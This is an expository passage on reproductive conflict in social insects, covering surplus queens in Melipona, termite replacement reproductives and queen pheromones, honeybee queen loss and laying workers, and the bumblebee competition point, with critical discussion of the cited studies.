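### Surplus queens in *Melipona*

*Melipona* workers have much less control. They fill a cell with food, the queen lays an egg on top, and the workers seal the cell. Every cell is the same size, and *Melipona* queens are no larger than workers, so each female larva has enough food to become either a queen or a worker.

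Published estimates of the share of larvae that become queens vary widely. Wenseleers and colleagues give a range of 5% to 14%, Ratnieks and Wenseleers give a figure of up to 20%, and older reviews put the average at about 22%. Much of the difference probably comes from food. One of the older figures counted only pupae that weighed more than 72 milligrams, and another counted only larvae that had received at least 125% of the normal amount of food. In the largest compilation, Ferreira and colleagues found an average of 9.65% across 21 species. A typical share is therefore about 10%, although it can reach 20% or more when larvae are well fed.

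The colony needs only one or two of these queens a year, so workers kill most of the others, as Jarau, Van Veen and colleagues describe in *Die Exekution junger Königinnen bei der stachellosen Biene Melipona beecheii*. Workers may also imprison some in wax-and-resin cells or empty storage pots, according to *Stingless bee classification and biology (Hymenoptera, Apidae)*. If the colony's queen dies, an imprisoned queen can replace her.

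Ferreira and colleagues reasonably conclude that insurance against losing the queen cannot explain the surplus. Other stingless bees also lose queens, but in those species and the honeybee combined, only 0.07% of females become queens. The surplus is more than a hundred times as large.

The heavy killing of surplus queens does not select for larvae that become workers, probably because all *Melipona* queens are raised in the same kind of cell. The killing leaves each young queen with about the same chance of heading the next swarm, an assumption already built into the formula.

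The original formula predicts between 14% and 20%, which seemed to fit when the accepted average was 22%. *Heirs and spares* (Ratnieks, 2001) had reached the same range with a genetic model. As better data lowered the average, the prediction began to look about twice as high as it should be. Ferreira and colleagues traced the error to the assumption that a colony loses output in direct proportion to the queens it rears.

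Their correction follows from how colonies grow. On average, a *Melipona* worker lives about 41 days and builds about two cells, which yield roughly 1.8 females. More than half of these females must become workers to replace those that die, so a colony stops growing if 45% become queens. If 10% do, growth slows by about 22%, and the colony takes correspondingly longer to produce a swarm. With this steeper loss of growth, the predicted proportion of queens is 9.97%. The close match is impressive because the researchers estimated the loss from separate data on worker lifespan and cell building. But the prediction is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 4.9% to 13.5%.

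The effect of kinship has less support. In *Tragedy of the commons in Melipona bees*, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2004) compared four species and found fewer queens where workers produced more of the males, as the formula predicts. The table shows their estimates alongside the later ones from Ferreira and colleagues.

| Species | Males that are workers' sons (2024) | Females becoming queens (2004) | Females becoming queens (2024) |
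|---|---|---|---|
| *M. beecheii* | 1% | 15.8% | 11.2% |
| *M. subnitida* | 36% | 7.1% | 7.6% |
| *M. quadrifasciata* | 64% | 8.6% | 7.0% |
| *M. favosa* | 95% | 5.1% | 7.8% |

In the later data, *M. beecheii* still rears the most queens, but the other three species hardly differ. Ferreira and colleagues give both figures for eight species, and the rank correlation across them is only about −0.29, where −1 would fit the prediction perfectly. They consider the estimates for individual species too imprecise for such a comparison. The data do not contradict the predicted effect of kinship, but the four-species result now looks less reliable.

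### Do genes decide a *Melipona* larva's caste?

In 1950, the geneticist Warwick Kerr proposed that a *Melipona* female can become a queen only if she has two different versions of each of two genes. Her mate, with a single set of chromosomes, would have only one version of each. For each gene, a daughter would have a one-half chance of inheriting a version from her mother that differs from her father's, so a quarter of all daughters could become queens. Poor feeding would turn some of these into workers, which would explain why fewer than 25% of daughters usually become queens.

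The hypothesis is still influential, but *Epigenetic modifications and their relation to caste and sex determination* (2017) notes that nobody had identified either gene. The role of food is easier to demonstrate. Darchen and Delage-Darchen (*Le déterminisme des castes chez les Mélipones*, 1975) halved the number of *M. beecheii* queens by underfeeding larvae and doubled it by overfeeding them. They concluded that any female egg could develop into either caste.

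A later experiment in Costa Rica suggested that workers might influence caste with a chemical. Researchers injected 10 micrograms of geraniol, a substance from the glands of workers that provision cells, into sealed *M. beecheii* cells. Queens emerged from 39 of 158 treated cells (25%) and from 20 of 212 untreated cells (9%). The 25% rate matches Kerr's prediction. The researchers concluded that workers restrict queen production by adding enough geraniol to only some cells.

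The experiment is not conclusive. It used one colony, the researchers did not puncture the control cells, and the result is compatible with a true figure between about 18% and 32%. They also had not yet measured how geraniol varies between natural cells. Full worker control would also make it hard to explain why workers rear so many queens and then kill them. Not every substance from the workers' glands has this effect. *10-hydroxy-2E-decenoic acid (10HDA) does not promote caste differentiation in Melipona scutellaris* tested a major acid of honeybee royal jelly and found no such effect.

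A genetic mechanism would not rule out conflict between larvae and workers. The formula gives the proportion of queens that selection favours, and Kerr's hypothesis only describes how a larva becomes one. Selection could still act on other genes that change how much food or geraniol a larva needs to become a queen.

Genes influence caste much more directly in some ants. Norman, Darras and colleagues (2016), in *Cryptic lineages hybridize for worker production in the harvester ant Messor barbarus*, found two genetic lineages in Iberian populations of *M. barbarus*. Workers always had parents from different lineages, whereas queens always had parents from the same one. A female's caste in these populations depends on which male fathered her, and neither she nor the adults who feed her can change it.

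### The dwarf queens of *Schwarziana*

Most stingless bees rear queens in large cells, as honeybees do, but in some species a few larvae in worker cells also become queens. Wenseleers, Ratnieks and colleagues (2005), in *Working-class royalty*, opened 90 combs from 19 Brazilian colonies of one such species, *Schwarziana quadripunctata*. They found 11,574 females: 11,495 workers, 11 normal queens from queen cells and 68 dwarf queens from worker cells. Dwarf queens made up 86% of all queens, although only 0.6% of the females in worker cells had become queens.

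Dwarf queens had an average dry weight of 5.4 milligrams, close to the workers' 5.1 and far below the normal queens' 14.3. They had therefore developed on a worker's ration of food, not in cells that workers had accidentally overfilled. They were also not failed workers, because they headed 12 of the 54 colonies the researchers examined.

| | Dwarf queens | Normal queens | Dwarfs per normal queen |
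|---|---|---|---|
| Reared | 68 | 11 | 6.2 |
| Heading colonies | 12 | 42 | 0.29 |

If dwarf and normal queens had the same chance of success, there would be about 6.2 dwarfs for every normal queen among the heads of colonies. The actual ratio is 0.29, so a dwarf queen's relative survival is 0.29/6.2, or about 4.6%. With only 11 normal queens in the sample, the true value could be from about 2% to 11%. This figure also reflects everything that happens between emergence and heading a colony, including how long each kind of queen reigns. Killing is probably the main reason it is so low, since workers often eliminate dwarf queens but keep normal ones in special cells for later use.

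Wenseleers and colleagues argue that low survival and low fertility explain why so few larvae become dwarf queens. Low survival alone does not seem to be enough to explain this. Their 2004 model implies that with about 1,050 females in worker cells for every queen cell, and a relative survival of 4.6%, about 18% of those females should become queens. For that share to reach zero, relative survival would have to fall below about 0.4%.

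Fertility, which the model leaves out, probably accounts for much of the difference. A full sister's offspring are worth three-quarters as much to a larva as her own, so the larva does better as a worker if she would lay fewer than 75% as many eggs as that sister. A dwarf queen's ovaries weigh about two-thirds as much as a normal queen's (roughly 63 versus 95 milligrams). If egg-laying is proportional to ovary weight, dwarf queens fall just below the threshold, which would explain why they are rare but not why they exist. Ovary weight is too rough a measure of lifetime fertility to settle the question.

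Ferreira and colleagues think *Melipona* may have begun in the same way. Its ancestors could rear queens in large cells, and small queens from ordinary cells may have become so common that building the large ones was no longer worthwhile.

Some small queens develop from larvae that were already going to become queens, rather than from larvae that escaped a worker's fate. In a North American moss ant, some colonies have wingless queens that look partly like workers, and some biologists had proposed that they were workers that had evolved to cheat. Arsenault, Bienvenu and colleagues (2026), in *A supergene converts queen-destined larvae into a novel caste in ants*, found that all of these queens, and none of the winged ones, carried one version of a large block of linked genes. The block changes larvae that would have become queens anyway, so it affects what kind of queen develops but not which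 larvae become queens.

### Do workers favour their full sisters?

When a queen has mated with many males, each worker would gain by feeding royal jelly to larvae of her own patriline (those that share her father) so that they become queens. Favouring close kin in this way is called nepotism.

To look for nepotism, researchers genotype young queens and workers and compare how often each father appears in the two groups. Some honeybee studies have found certain patrilines overrepresented among the queens, but this is weak evidence of nepotism because colonies rear so few queens that chance alone can produce large differences. If ten fathers were equally likely to sire each of 20 queens, at least one father would sire five or more of them in over a third of colonies.

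Even a real excess of some patrilines among new queens could have a cause other than nepotism. Larvae of those patrilines might be better at attracting food or respond more strongly to it, in which case workers of every patriline would favour them. The patriline evidence does not establish that nurses of each patriline give more food to their own full sisters. A convincing test of this would have to genotype the nurses as well.

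There are also good reasons to expect little nepotism. Many workers feed each queen larva, and in a colony with ten fathers only about one in ten of those workers is the larva's full sister. The rest would gain by favouring a different larva. Workers would also need to recognise their full sisters, which Bourke thinks they cannot do, and any larvae they neglected or killed by mistake would be a loss to the whole colony.

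## How do termite kings and queens keep their monopoly?

In many termites, a helper of either sex can still become a breeder by moulting, whereas a female honeybee that has developed as a worker can never head a colony. Termites have no pupal stage, and in many species immature individuals do the work. *A new narrative for social immunity research in termites* (2026) describes what is probably the ancestral system, in which an immature termite can moult into a more advanced stage, a less advanced one or the same one. It can also become a breeder without growing wings. In other species, development splits early and irreversibly into nymphs, which have wing buds, and workers, which do not.

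Most colonies begin with a winged male and female that leave their home nests, shed their wings and mate in a closed cavity. Husseneder and Sun write in *Reproductive Strategies in Insect Societies* that this first king and queen stay together for life, and that the queen can eventually lay tens of thousands of eggs a day. Their daughters could replace the queen and their sons could replace the king, so both have a breeding position to defend.

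### How kinship differs

Termites of both sexes have two sets of chromosomes. If the king and queen are unrelated, a helper's relatedness is 0.5 to its brothers, its sisters and any offspring it has with an unrelated mate, whereas full sisters in ants and bees have a relatedness of 0.75. Unfertilised termite eggs do not produce sons, so an unmated helper cannot compete with the queen to produce males, and the two-mate threshold for worker policing does not apply.

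A helper that breeds at home usually mates with a close relative. Suppose the queen dies and one of her daughters mates with the king. Any other helper has a 0.5 chance of sharing a given gene copy with the king, and the same chance with the daughter. Each parent passes on half of its genes, so the helper's relatedness to the new brood is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, the same as to its siblings. It is also 0.5 if a brother and sister replace both parents. The other helpers therefore have no reason based on kinship to prefer one of these pairs to another.

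The new queen gains more, because she passes on half of her own genes and the king passes on the same copies with probability 0.25, making her relatedness to her offspring 0.75. By this calculation, she would benefit from replacing her mother even while her mother was alive. But if inbred offspring survive less than two-thirds as well as outbred ones, she does better by leaving the breeding to her mother. After her mother's death, the alternative is usually a sister's brood, which would be just as inbred, so she does better by breeding herself. It is unclear how often inbreeding lowers survival enough to matter, because Husseneder and Sun describe termites as remarkably tolerant of it.

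A female helper also has to change her body before she can breed. Ye, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Molecular basis of reproductive plasticity of termites under environmental stresses* that female workers in *Reticulitermes*, a common genus of subterranean termites, cannot produce mature eggs until they moult into a visibly different form, although male workers can mate with queens. Nestmates can therefore attack a rival female directly instead of searching for her eggs.

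### Replacement reproductives

A replacement reproductive, or neotenic, is a termite that becomes a breeder inside its own colony, usually after a king or queen is lost. Matsuura's *Multifunctional Queen Pheromone and Maintenance of Reproductive Harmony in Termite Colonies* cites a survey that found neotenics in 61.7% of the genera of lower termites, which have gut protozoa. The survey found them in only 13.4% of the genera of higher termites, which lack these protozoa and make up more than 70% of termite species.

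Replacement reproductives can develop from nymphs or from workers. In the Japanese termite *R. speratus*, nymphs seem to have priority. All 3,029 replacement reproductives in Matsuura's data from natural colonies had developed from nymphs, although workers became breeders in laboratory groups without nymphs. Ye and colleagues cite a later study that found some worker-derived females in the field, but no worker-derived males.

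How soon termites start replacing a lost king and queen varies by species. In *Zootermopsis angusticollis* and *Kalotermes flavicollis*, which have small colonies, 48 hours without them is enough to trigger the development of new breeders. In *Prorhinotermes simplex*, orphaned groups of 50 workers and ten soldiers start producing breeders of both sexes after about ten days, according to *Extended longevity of termite kings and queens is accompanied by extranuclear localization*.

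Ye and colleagues isolated similar groups from three Chinese species of *Reticulitermes*. In two of them, new queens appeared after about four weeks. Several genes derived from transposable elements (DNA sequences that can move around the genome) became more active in the heads of isolated workers, then less active once a new queen emerged. Workers thus seem to go through a cycle of inhibition, activation and renewed inhibition. In the third species, *R. aculabialis*, no worker became a breeder, and the isolated workers died after 16 weeks. Ye and colleagues conclude that workers do not start turning into breeders when severe stress threatens their survival. This is plausible, but the three species lived under the same conditions, so some other difference between the species could explain the result.

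Juvenile hormone affects which adult role an immature termite takes. *Effect of Norharmane in vitro on Juvenile Hormone Epoxide Hydrolase Activity* explains that high levels lead to soldiers and low levels to replacement reproductives. *Male neotenic reproductives accelerate additional differentiation of female reproductives* reports that existing male breeders speed up the development of new queens by lowering levels of the hormone. *Sex-specific inhibition and stimulation of worker-reproductive transition in a termite* (Sun, Haynes and colleagues, 2017) found that replacement reproductives in the eastern subterranean termite, *R. flavipes*, inhibit workers of their own sex from becoming breeders but stimulate workers of the opposite sex to do so. This would help an orphaned colony obtain both a king and a queen.

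Replacement reproductives can develop while a founder is still present, according to *Neotenic Phenotype and Sex Ratios Provide Insight into Developmental Pathways*. The paper describes field populations of *R. flavipes* in which a few dozen to several hundred replacement reproductives developed each spring.

### Scents that inhibit new queens

Biologists have suspected since the 1930s that termite queens inhibit rivals chemically. *Social interactions affecting caste development through physiological actions in termites* recounts that Karlson and Lüscher used this idea when they first defined the word "pheromone". *Identification of a pheromone regulating caste differentiation in termites* (Matsuura, Himuro and colleagues, 2010) reported the first inhibitory compounds identified in termites, two from *R. speratus*.

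The researchers kept groups of nymphs and workers with or without a fertile queen. Her presence greatly reduced the number of new queens but did not significantly affect the number of new kings. She still inhibited new queens when confined to a double-mesh cage, so the signal travelled through the air. The air around 100 queens contained two compounds that workers and nymphs did not produce, n-butyl-n-butyrate and 2-methyl-1-butanol, in a ratio of about 2:1. A synthetic blend of the two, evaporating slowly from a ceramic ball, had a similar effect to live queens, but neither compound worked alone.

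NC State (2010) points out that this blend acts directly on developing termites, whereas the honeybee queen's pheromone prevents new queens by changing how workers rear larvae. The blend also follows fertility closely, as the honest signal hypothesis predicts, and the researchers could no longer detect it when queens stopped laying. Eggs emit both compounds too. Adding 100 eggs a day to queenless groups inhibited the development of new queens, while adding 20 had no significant effect. Eggs killed by freezing emitted neither compound, so live eggs probably make them themselves.

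The same blend makes existing queens lay fewer eggs. In groups of 200 workers, three queens together laid about as many eggs as one queen alone. The blend may therefore help keep the number of eggs within what the workers can rear. It also slows the growth of a fungus that mimics termite eggs and can consume real ones, and the blend's original function may have been to slow this fungus.

In *Identification of a queen primer pheromone in higher termites*, Dolejšová, Křivánek and colleagues (2022) found a different inhibitor in *Embiratermes neotenicus*. Its mature queens and eggs carry nerolidol, a volatile alcohol absent from workers, soldiers and nymphs. The researchers tested nerolidol on nymphs from three colonies. For each treatment, they used five groups of nine female nymphs, kept with workers and soldiers. The table shows how many of the 45 nymphs in each treatment became queens.

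| Colony | No queens or nerolidol | Ten live queens per group | Nerolidol equal to ten queens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (72 hours) | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| Second (60 hours) | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Third (60 hours) | 9 | 1 | 1 |

In the second and third colonies, mesh kept the termites from touching the source of the nerolidol, so the chemical must act through the air. However, the dose was high, equivalent to more than one queen per nymph. At a dose equivalent to one queen, six nymphs in the first colony became queens, not significantly fewer than the 13 in the controls. The tests were also too short to show whether nerolidol prevents nymphs from becoming queens or only delays the change.

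Matsuura suggests that airborne signals evolved as colonies grew too large for every member to touch the queen. In termites that spend their whole lives in one piece of wood, colonies reach at most 600 to 8,000 members, and inhibition depends on touch.

### Recognising kings and queens

Termites also need to recognise breeders at close range. Workers and soldiers of *R. flavipes* shake their bodies rapidly near a king or queen. In *Identification of a queen and king recognition pheromone in the subterranean termite*, Funaro, Böröczky and colleagues (2018) counted an average of 23 shakes per session near replacement queens and 42 near replacement kings, but only six near workers. They found heneicosane, an unbranched hydrocarbon with 21 carbon atoms, on the breeders but not on workers.

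Glass dummies coated with heneicosane also made termites shake. When the dummies carried scent from the colony's own workers as well, termites responded much as they did to a live queen. A similar hydrocarbon, tetracosane, did not increase shaking. The experiment shows that heneicosane helps termites recognise breeders, but it did not test whether the compound stops other termites from becoming breeders.

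Even in this species, heneicosane does not reliably distinguish kings and queens. *Distinct chemical blends produced by different reproductive castes in the subterranean termite* (Eyer, Salin and colleagues, 2021) reports that in Texas it was found on 46 of 61 replacement queens, eight of 15 replacement kings and seven of ten soldiers, but on none of more than 200 founding kings and queens. Nearly all those founders came from young colonies, although the few mature ones lacked it too. Eyer and colleagues suggest that replacement reproductives advertise their status more strongly because they have more rivals. In most termites, castes differ mainly in the amounts of the hydrocarbons they share, according to *Comparative Patterns of Cuticular Hydrocarbon Diversity in Termites Across Castes* (2026).

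The scents that kings use to inhibit new kings are less well understood. In 2019, Husseneder and Sun wrote that the active substances were still unknown.

### The *Neofem* genes

Workers of the drywood termite *Cryptotermes secundus* can become replacement reproductives after a single moult. *Molecular basis for the reproductive division of labour in a lower termite* compared gene activity in workers and replacement queens and found five genes that were much more active in the queens. One of them, *Neofem2*, probably codes for a protein that cells in the queen's head secrete.

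In 2009, Korb and colleagues found that a queen needs *Neofem2* to suppress reproduction by workers. The gene codes for a β-glycosidase, an enzyme that splits sugars from other molecules (*Characterization of Head Transcriptome and Analysis of Gene Expression Involved in Caste*). The enzyme might help produce a signal or form part of one. There is a precedent in *R. speratus*, whose workers recognise eggs partly by a digestive enzyme of the same general type on the egg surface. But the 2009 finding does not show which chemical the workers detect.

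Another gene from this work, *Neofem4*, is more clearly connected with scent because it helps make hydrocarbons. Funaro and colleagues cite evidence that suppressing it interfered with queen recognition and increased aggression in the colony. This supports a role for hydrocarbons in recognition but, again, does not show that they inhibit new breeders.

### Killing the surplus

When inhibition ends after the royal pair is lost, many helpers in some lower termites moult into replacement reproductives, Ratnieks and Wenseleers report, although the colony needs only one of each sex. Nestmates kill the surplus reproductives. So many helpers may try to breed because each is more closely related to its own offspring than to a nestmate's. *Melipona* bees similarly produce more queens than the colony needs.

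In *R. flavipes*, an older replacement reproductive bites a younger one and then performs an alarm behaviour. Workers respond by eating the injured rival, and the older one inherits the breeding position (Sun, Hampton and colleagues, 2020, *Cooperative policing behaviour regulates reproductive division of labour in a termite*).

Sun and colleagues call this policing because workers help to remove a breeder. If all the rivals are the workers' full siblings, the workers gain nothing in relatedness whichever one wins. They could still benefit if having fewer breeders left more labour and food for the brood, and they recover some food by eating the loser. They may also be responding more to the loser's injury than to her fertility, in which case the older breeder does most of the policing. Killing does not always leave a single pair, since some *R. flavipes* populations have large numbers of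 replacement reproductives.

An orphaned colony may accept breeders of another species. *Caste-Dependent Interspecific Tolerance Permits Alien Reproductives to Reproduce Within Host Colonies* (2026) reports that kings and queens of *R. labralis* could breed in orphaned laboratory groups of *R. aculabialis*. How often this happens in nature is not known.

### Asexual queen succession

If ordinary offspring replace the founders, the colony becomes inbred. *Diversity of Termite Breeding Systems* describes colonies in which several closely related descendants of the founding pair breed with one another. Some termites avoid much of this inbreeding through asexual queen succession, in which daughters from unfertilised eggs (thelytoky, as in the Cape honeybee) replace the queen.

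The founding queen produces workers, soldiers and future winged breeders sexually, but she produces some female nymphs without the king's sperm. These nymphs become replacement queens and mate with the founding king, who is unrelated to them. They can also produce further replacement queens asexually. A mature *R. speratus* colony usually has one founding king and an average of 55 replacement queens, almost all of them the founding queen's asexual daughters.

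The table shows average relatedness to the next brood, assuming that the founders are unrelated and the helper is one of their sexually produced offspring.

| Breeders | Founding queen | Founding king | Helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding pair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| King and a sexually produced daughter | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| King and an asexual daughter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When an asexually produced daughter takes over, the founding queen keeps her genetic share of the colony's offspring after her death, because every gene the daughter carries came from her. If a sexually produced daughter took over, the founding queen's relatedness to the brood would fall by half.

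The asexual daughters are not exact copies of their mother, although Husseneder and Sun call them clones. The egg obtains its second set of chromosomes from the mother's own genetic material, so a daughter can have two identical versions of a gene where her mother had two different ones. A large group of daughters can still preserve both versions between them. If each daughter keeps one of the two versions at random, the chance that all of them keep the same one is 50% with two daughters and about 0.2% with ten.

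The system also requires asexually produced nymphs to become queens more readily than other nymphs. Dolejšová and colleagues isolated 51 female nymphs from three *Embiratermes* colonies where they expected most to be asexually produced, and 14 became queens within three days. Another 51 nymphs, most of them probably sexually produced, came from three colonies preparing to release winged breeders. None of these became queens in that time. The comparison does not separate the nymphs' origin from the state of their colonies, so either could explain the difference.

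New queens may not inhibit their sisters immediately. Dolejšová and colleagues detected no nerolidol in queens nine hours after they moulted, but found it in queens that had moulted ten or 14 days earlier. Several nymphs might therefore become queens before the first new queen's scent can stop them, which could help explain why these colonies have so many queens.

Hellemans, Dolejšová and colleagues (2019) reported in *Widespread occurrence of asexual reproduction in higher termites of the Termes group* that asexual queen succession had been documented in six species from three lineages. Eggs restore their second set of chromosomes differently in each lineage, which suggests that thelytoky evolved separately in each. Kobayashi and Miyaguni (2016) found in *Facultative parthenogenesis in the Ryukyu drywood termite Neotermes koshunensis* that isolated females of another species could also produce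 offspring without males, although fewer of their eggs hatched. Asexual queen succession may have evolved from occasional thelytoky of this kind.

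## What happens when the queen dies or her season ends?

An orphaned termite colony can turn its helpers into breeders, but a honeybee colony can rear a new queen only from an egg or a young larva. A queen that dies suddenly leaves plenty of both, but her last eggs hatch after three days. According to *Honey bees consider larval nutritional status rather than genetic relatedness*, female larvae can become queens only until the end of their third larval stage, roughly three days after hatching. The colony therefore has about six days to start rearing a new queen.

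### From queen loss to a new queen

Workers soon notice that the queen is gone, because her pheromone reaches them mainly by touch and its effect fades without fresh contact. They enlarge some worker cells into hanging queen cells and supply them with royal jelly. The days in the table are approximate and apply when the queen dies suddenly in summer.

| Days after queen loss | Event |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Workers start emergency queen cells |
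| 3 | The old queen's last eggs hatch |
| 6 | The last female larvae become too old to develop as queens |
| 12–16 | New queens emerge |
| 18–25 | The surviving queen makes her mating flights |
| 21 | The old queen's last workers emerge |
| 25–30 | The new queen starts to lay |

A queen reared from a day-old larva emerges about 12 days after a colony loses its queen, and one reared from a freshly laid egg takes about 16. *High-Quality Queens Produce High-Quality Offspring Queens* reports that workers prefer to rear emergency queens from eggs and that these queens are of higher quality, although beekeepers usually describe emergency queens as coming from young larvae. When workers do use larvae, they seem to choose them by how well fed they are, not by kinship.

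Newly emerged queens are aggressive, as *Social and nutritional factors controlling the growth of honey bee queens* notes. The first to emerge usually stings her rivals to death inside their cells, and queens that emerge together fight. This favors queens reared from older larvae, who emerge sooner but have had less time on a queen's diet. Workers can reduce the risk of a poor queen winning by tearing down some cells beforehand.

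About a week after emerging, the winner flies out and mates with five to 21 males over a few days. If a bird eats her or she fails to find her way home, the colony will by then have no larvae young enough to raise as a replacement.

### Replacing a failing queen

A colony can also replace a queen that is still alive, which beekeepers call supersedure. Workers build queen cells and the old queen lays eggs in them. These eggs are larger than the ones she lays in worker cells and produce larger queens. McAfee, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Elevated virus infection of honey bee queens reduces methyl oleate production*, cite evidence that colonies replacing a queen were 3.1 times as likely as others to die within 50 days, although the old queen's failure may have caused some of those deaths.

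McAfee and colleagues investigated how workers detect that a queen is failing. They injected caged queens with live viruses, inactivated viruses or saline. Among 27 queens, those with more virus had less methyl oleate, one of the compounds that attract workers to the queen. The other six compounds they measured showed no significant change. Queens prevented from laying freely also had smaller ovaries and less methyl oleate, even without an experimental infection. Workers may therefore detect reduced egg production rather than the virus itself.

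To test the workers' response, the researchers removed the queens from 15 colonies and split each colony in two. Ten of the 30 colonies received the five-compound mandibular blend, ten received the blend with methyl oleate, and ten received nothing. Based on the fitted model, colonies given the blend alone had about half as many active queen cells after 52 hours as untreated colonies, and colonies also given methyl oleate had about a quarter as many, but only the second reduction was significant.

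McAfee and colleagues' results do not establish their conclusion that methyl oleate is necessary to suppress queen rearing. One treatment had a significant effect and the other did not, but this does not show that the two treatments differ. The dose was also high, about ten queens' worth a day. Among 29 queens heading colonies in the field, methyl oleate increased with ovary mass but had no significant relationship with viral load.

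Other studies of how infection changes a queen's scent have had less consistent results. Adams and colleagues describe an experiment in which inactivated virus reduced 9-ODA and 9-HDA, two compounds that did not change significantly in the 2025 experiment. *Pheromone and morphometric features of honey bee (Apis mellifera) queens* reports that queens exposed to inactivated bacterial fragments tended to have less of the attractive compounds, especially methyl oleate, although their ovaries were about the same size as other queens'. If that result holds, smaller ovaries are not the only cause of the change. However, the two groups also differed in ancestry and supplier.

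Methyl oleate is linked to ovary mass, which makes it a better candidate for an honest signal than most other compounds in the honeybee queen's pheromone blend. But as McAfee and colleagues acknowledge, a fall in pheromone could trigger the queen's replacement under the queen control hypothesis too.

### Colonies with laying workers

A colony that fails to rear a queen, or whose new queen does not return from mating, becomes hopelessly queenless, a term used by Moritz, Lattorff and colleagues in *Social parasitism of queens and workers in the Cape honeybee*. With no queen or brood to inhibit them, many workers activate their ovaries. Châline, Ratnieks and Burke (2002) put the proportion at 5% to 24%, lower than the roughly 40% mentioned earlier, perhaps because it changes over the following weeks.

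The workers' eggs are easy to recognise. A queen lays one egg at the bottom of each cell, whereas laying workers often leave several in the same cell. Many of these eggs stick to the walls because a worker's abdomen is too short to reach the bottom. Workers also lay in the small cells meant for worker brood, and the males that develop there are undersized.

Policing normally stops at this stage. While the queen is alive, a worker that eats a nephew's egg makes room for a brother, but an orphaned colony has no more brothers to rear. If the queen had ten mates, a worker's average relatedness to a nephew is only 0.15, but rearing him still benefits her more than leaving the cell empty. She still gains by replacing the egg with one of her own.

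Workers do not always stop policing when their colony becomes hopelessly queenless. Châline, Martin and Ratnieks, in *Worker policing persists in a hopelessly queenless honey bee colony (Apis mellifera)*, describe a colony in which 12.6% of workers had active ovaries and many eggs appeared, but policing continued. Activating the ovaries and tolerating other workers' eggs must therefore be separate responses. A colony whose workers activate their ovaries but keep policing loses its last chance to produce males.

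A colony has little time to rear males after its queen dies. Her last daughters emerge about 21 days after her death. Workers lay the most eggs around day 31, and males take 24 days to develop, which means many of the males emerge around day 55. By then the youngest workers are almost five weeks old, and a summer worker usually lives for only about six. The colony dies out after rearing this last batch of males.

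### Rebels and intruders

Some workers that develop as larvae during a gap between queens, without the queen's mandibular pheromone, have unusual potential to breed. These rebel workers have more ovarioles than other workers and larger mandibular glands, which can make queen-like compounds. The glands that make food for larvae are smaller.

A colony is without a laying queen for a time whenever it swarms, because the old queen leaves before her successor starts to lay. The workers that stay behind later rear their sister's offspring. If the old queen had ten mates, a worker's average relatedness to the brood falls from 0.275 to 0.15, while her relatedness to her own sons remains 0.5. The absence of queen pheromone is therefore a fairly reliable sign to a larva that helping will soon be worth less.

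*Rebel honeybee workers have a tendency to become intraspecific reproductive parasites* tested whether rebels also breed in other colonies. The researchers split each of four colonies into one half with a queen and one without, let larvae of the same age grow in both, and reunited the halves once workers had sealed the cells. They marked the adults as they emerged and searched all 31 hives in the apiary 15 days later. Between 20.5% and 38.9% of the rebels had moved to another colony, compared with 2.6% to 7.6% of normal workers. Rebels also favoured the 12 queenless colonies over the 19 with queens, while normal workers showed no preference.

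The researchers did not test whether the intruders had sons, so the moves alone do not show parasitism. Some rebels may have got lost, since investing in reproduction could leave them worse at learning the way home. But rebels found in foreign colonies had more ovarioles than those that stayed, and the number of ovarioles is fixed before adulthood, so moving cannot have caused that difference. Poor navigation also does not easily explain the preference for queenless colonies.

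Queenless colonies attract intruders in Asian honeybees too. Nanork (2005), in *Reproductive conflicts in the Asian honey bees Apis florea and Apis cerana*, found that workers from other colonies had laid 35.6% of the eggs in queenless colonies of the red dwarf honeybee, *A. florea*, and were the mothers of 22.5% of the pupae. An intruder who lays there avoids the policing she would face in a colony with a queen, and the host workers rear her sons. If the egg and pupa samples are comparable, an intruder's egg was about half as likely as a native worker's to become a pupa, so the hosts may still have removed some of the foreign eggs.

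In the eastern honeybee, *A. cerana*, intruders produced fewer eggs and pupae than expected from their numbers. Nanork suggests that this species' different nests and very strict policing may explain the contrast.

Most intruders seem to come from colonies that are also queenless. In choice experiments by Chapman, Nanork and colleagues (2009), drifting workers were much more likely to join a queenless colony than one with a queen, but few workers left their own queen to do so. Chapman and colleagues suggest that a worker with a living mother gains more by rearing siblings at home than by having sons among strangers, whereas an orphaned worker gives up much less by leaving.

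### The bumblebee competition point

A honeybee colony can outlive many queens, but a bumblebee colony lasts a single season. In the buff-tailed bumblebee, *Bombus terrestris*, one singly mated queen founds the colony in spring and rears about 100 to 300 workers. She later begins to lay male eggs, at what is called the switch point. The competition point comes when her workers lay their first eggs, and around this time they also become aggressive towards the queen and one another.

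Researchers do not always see the first worker lay. In *Policing is more effective against eggs of non-natal versus natal workers*, Holland, Zanette and colleagues counted a colony as reaching the competition point if they saw any one of four signs: several open egg cells, egg-eating, fighting between queen and workers, or a worker laying. The recorded date can therefore be earlier or later than the date of the first worker-laid egg.

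Biologists have proposed three triggers for worker laying. One is the queen's switch to male eggs. Before the switch, a worker's egg would replace a sister, related to her by 0.75, but afterward it replaces a brother, related by only 0.25. Another is female larvae developing as queens, a sign to workers that the colony is finishing its growth and needs fewer new workers. The third is a decline in the queen's ability to suppress laying or in her fertility signal.

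*Reproductive Conflict in Bumblebees and the Evolution of Worker Policing* (Zanette, Miller and colleagues, 2012) found that the competition point followed the queen's switch to male eggs in all ten colonies studied. That fits the relatedness argument, but workers do not seem to start competing a fixed time after the first male egg. The gap is typically about two weeks in unmanipulated bumblebee colonies, but it averaged 6.8 days, with a standard deviation of five days, in the control colonies in *Queen Longevity and Fecundity Affect Conflict with Workers over Resource Inheritance* (Almond, Huggins and colleagues, 2018).

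Almond and colleagues also ran an experiment that is relevant to all three triggers, although they designed it to test whether workers monitor the queen's fertility. Starting just before they expected the queen to switch, they removed every new batch of eggs from 12 colonies on the day it appeared. In another 12 colonies, they took the eggs out and put them back. The competition point came 22 days after the start in the first group and 24 days in the second, but the difference was not significant.

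Male larvae pupate about 18 days after the queen lays the egg, so colonies without new eggs for 22 days should have had hardly any larvae left. Their workers still began to lay on time, so neither male larvae nor future queens can be a necessary trigger. Workers could, however, have detected male eggs in the hours before the researchers removed them. They could also have responded to the change in the queen's scent that causes female larvae to develop as queens.

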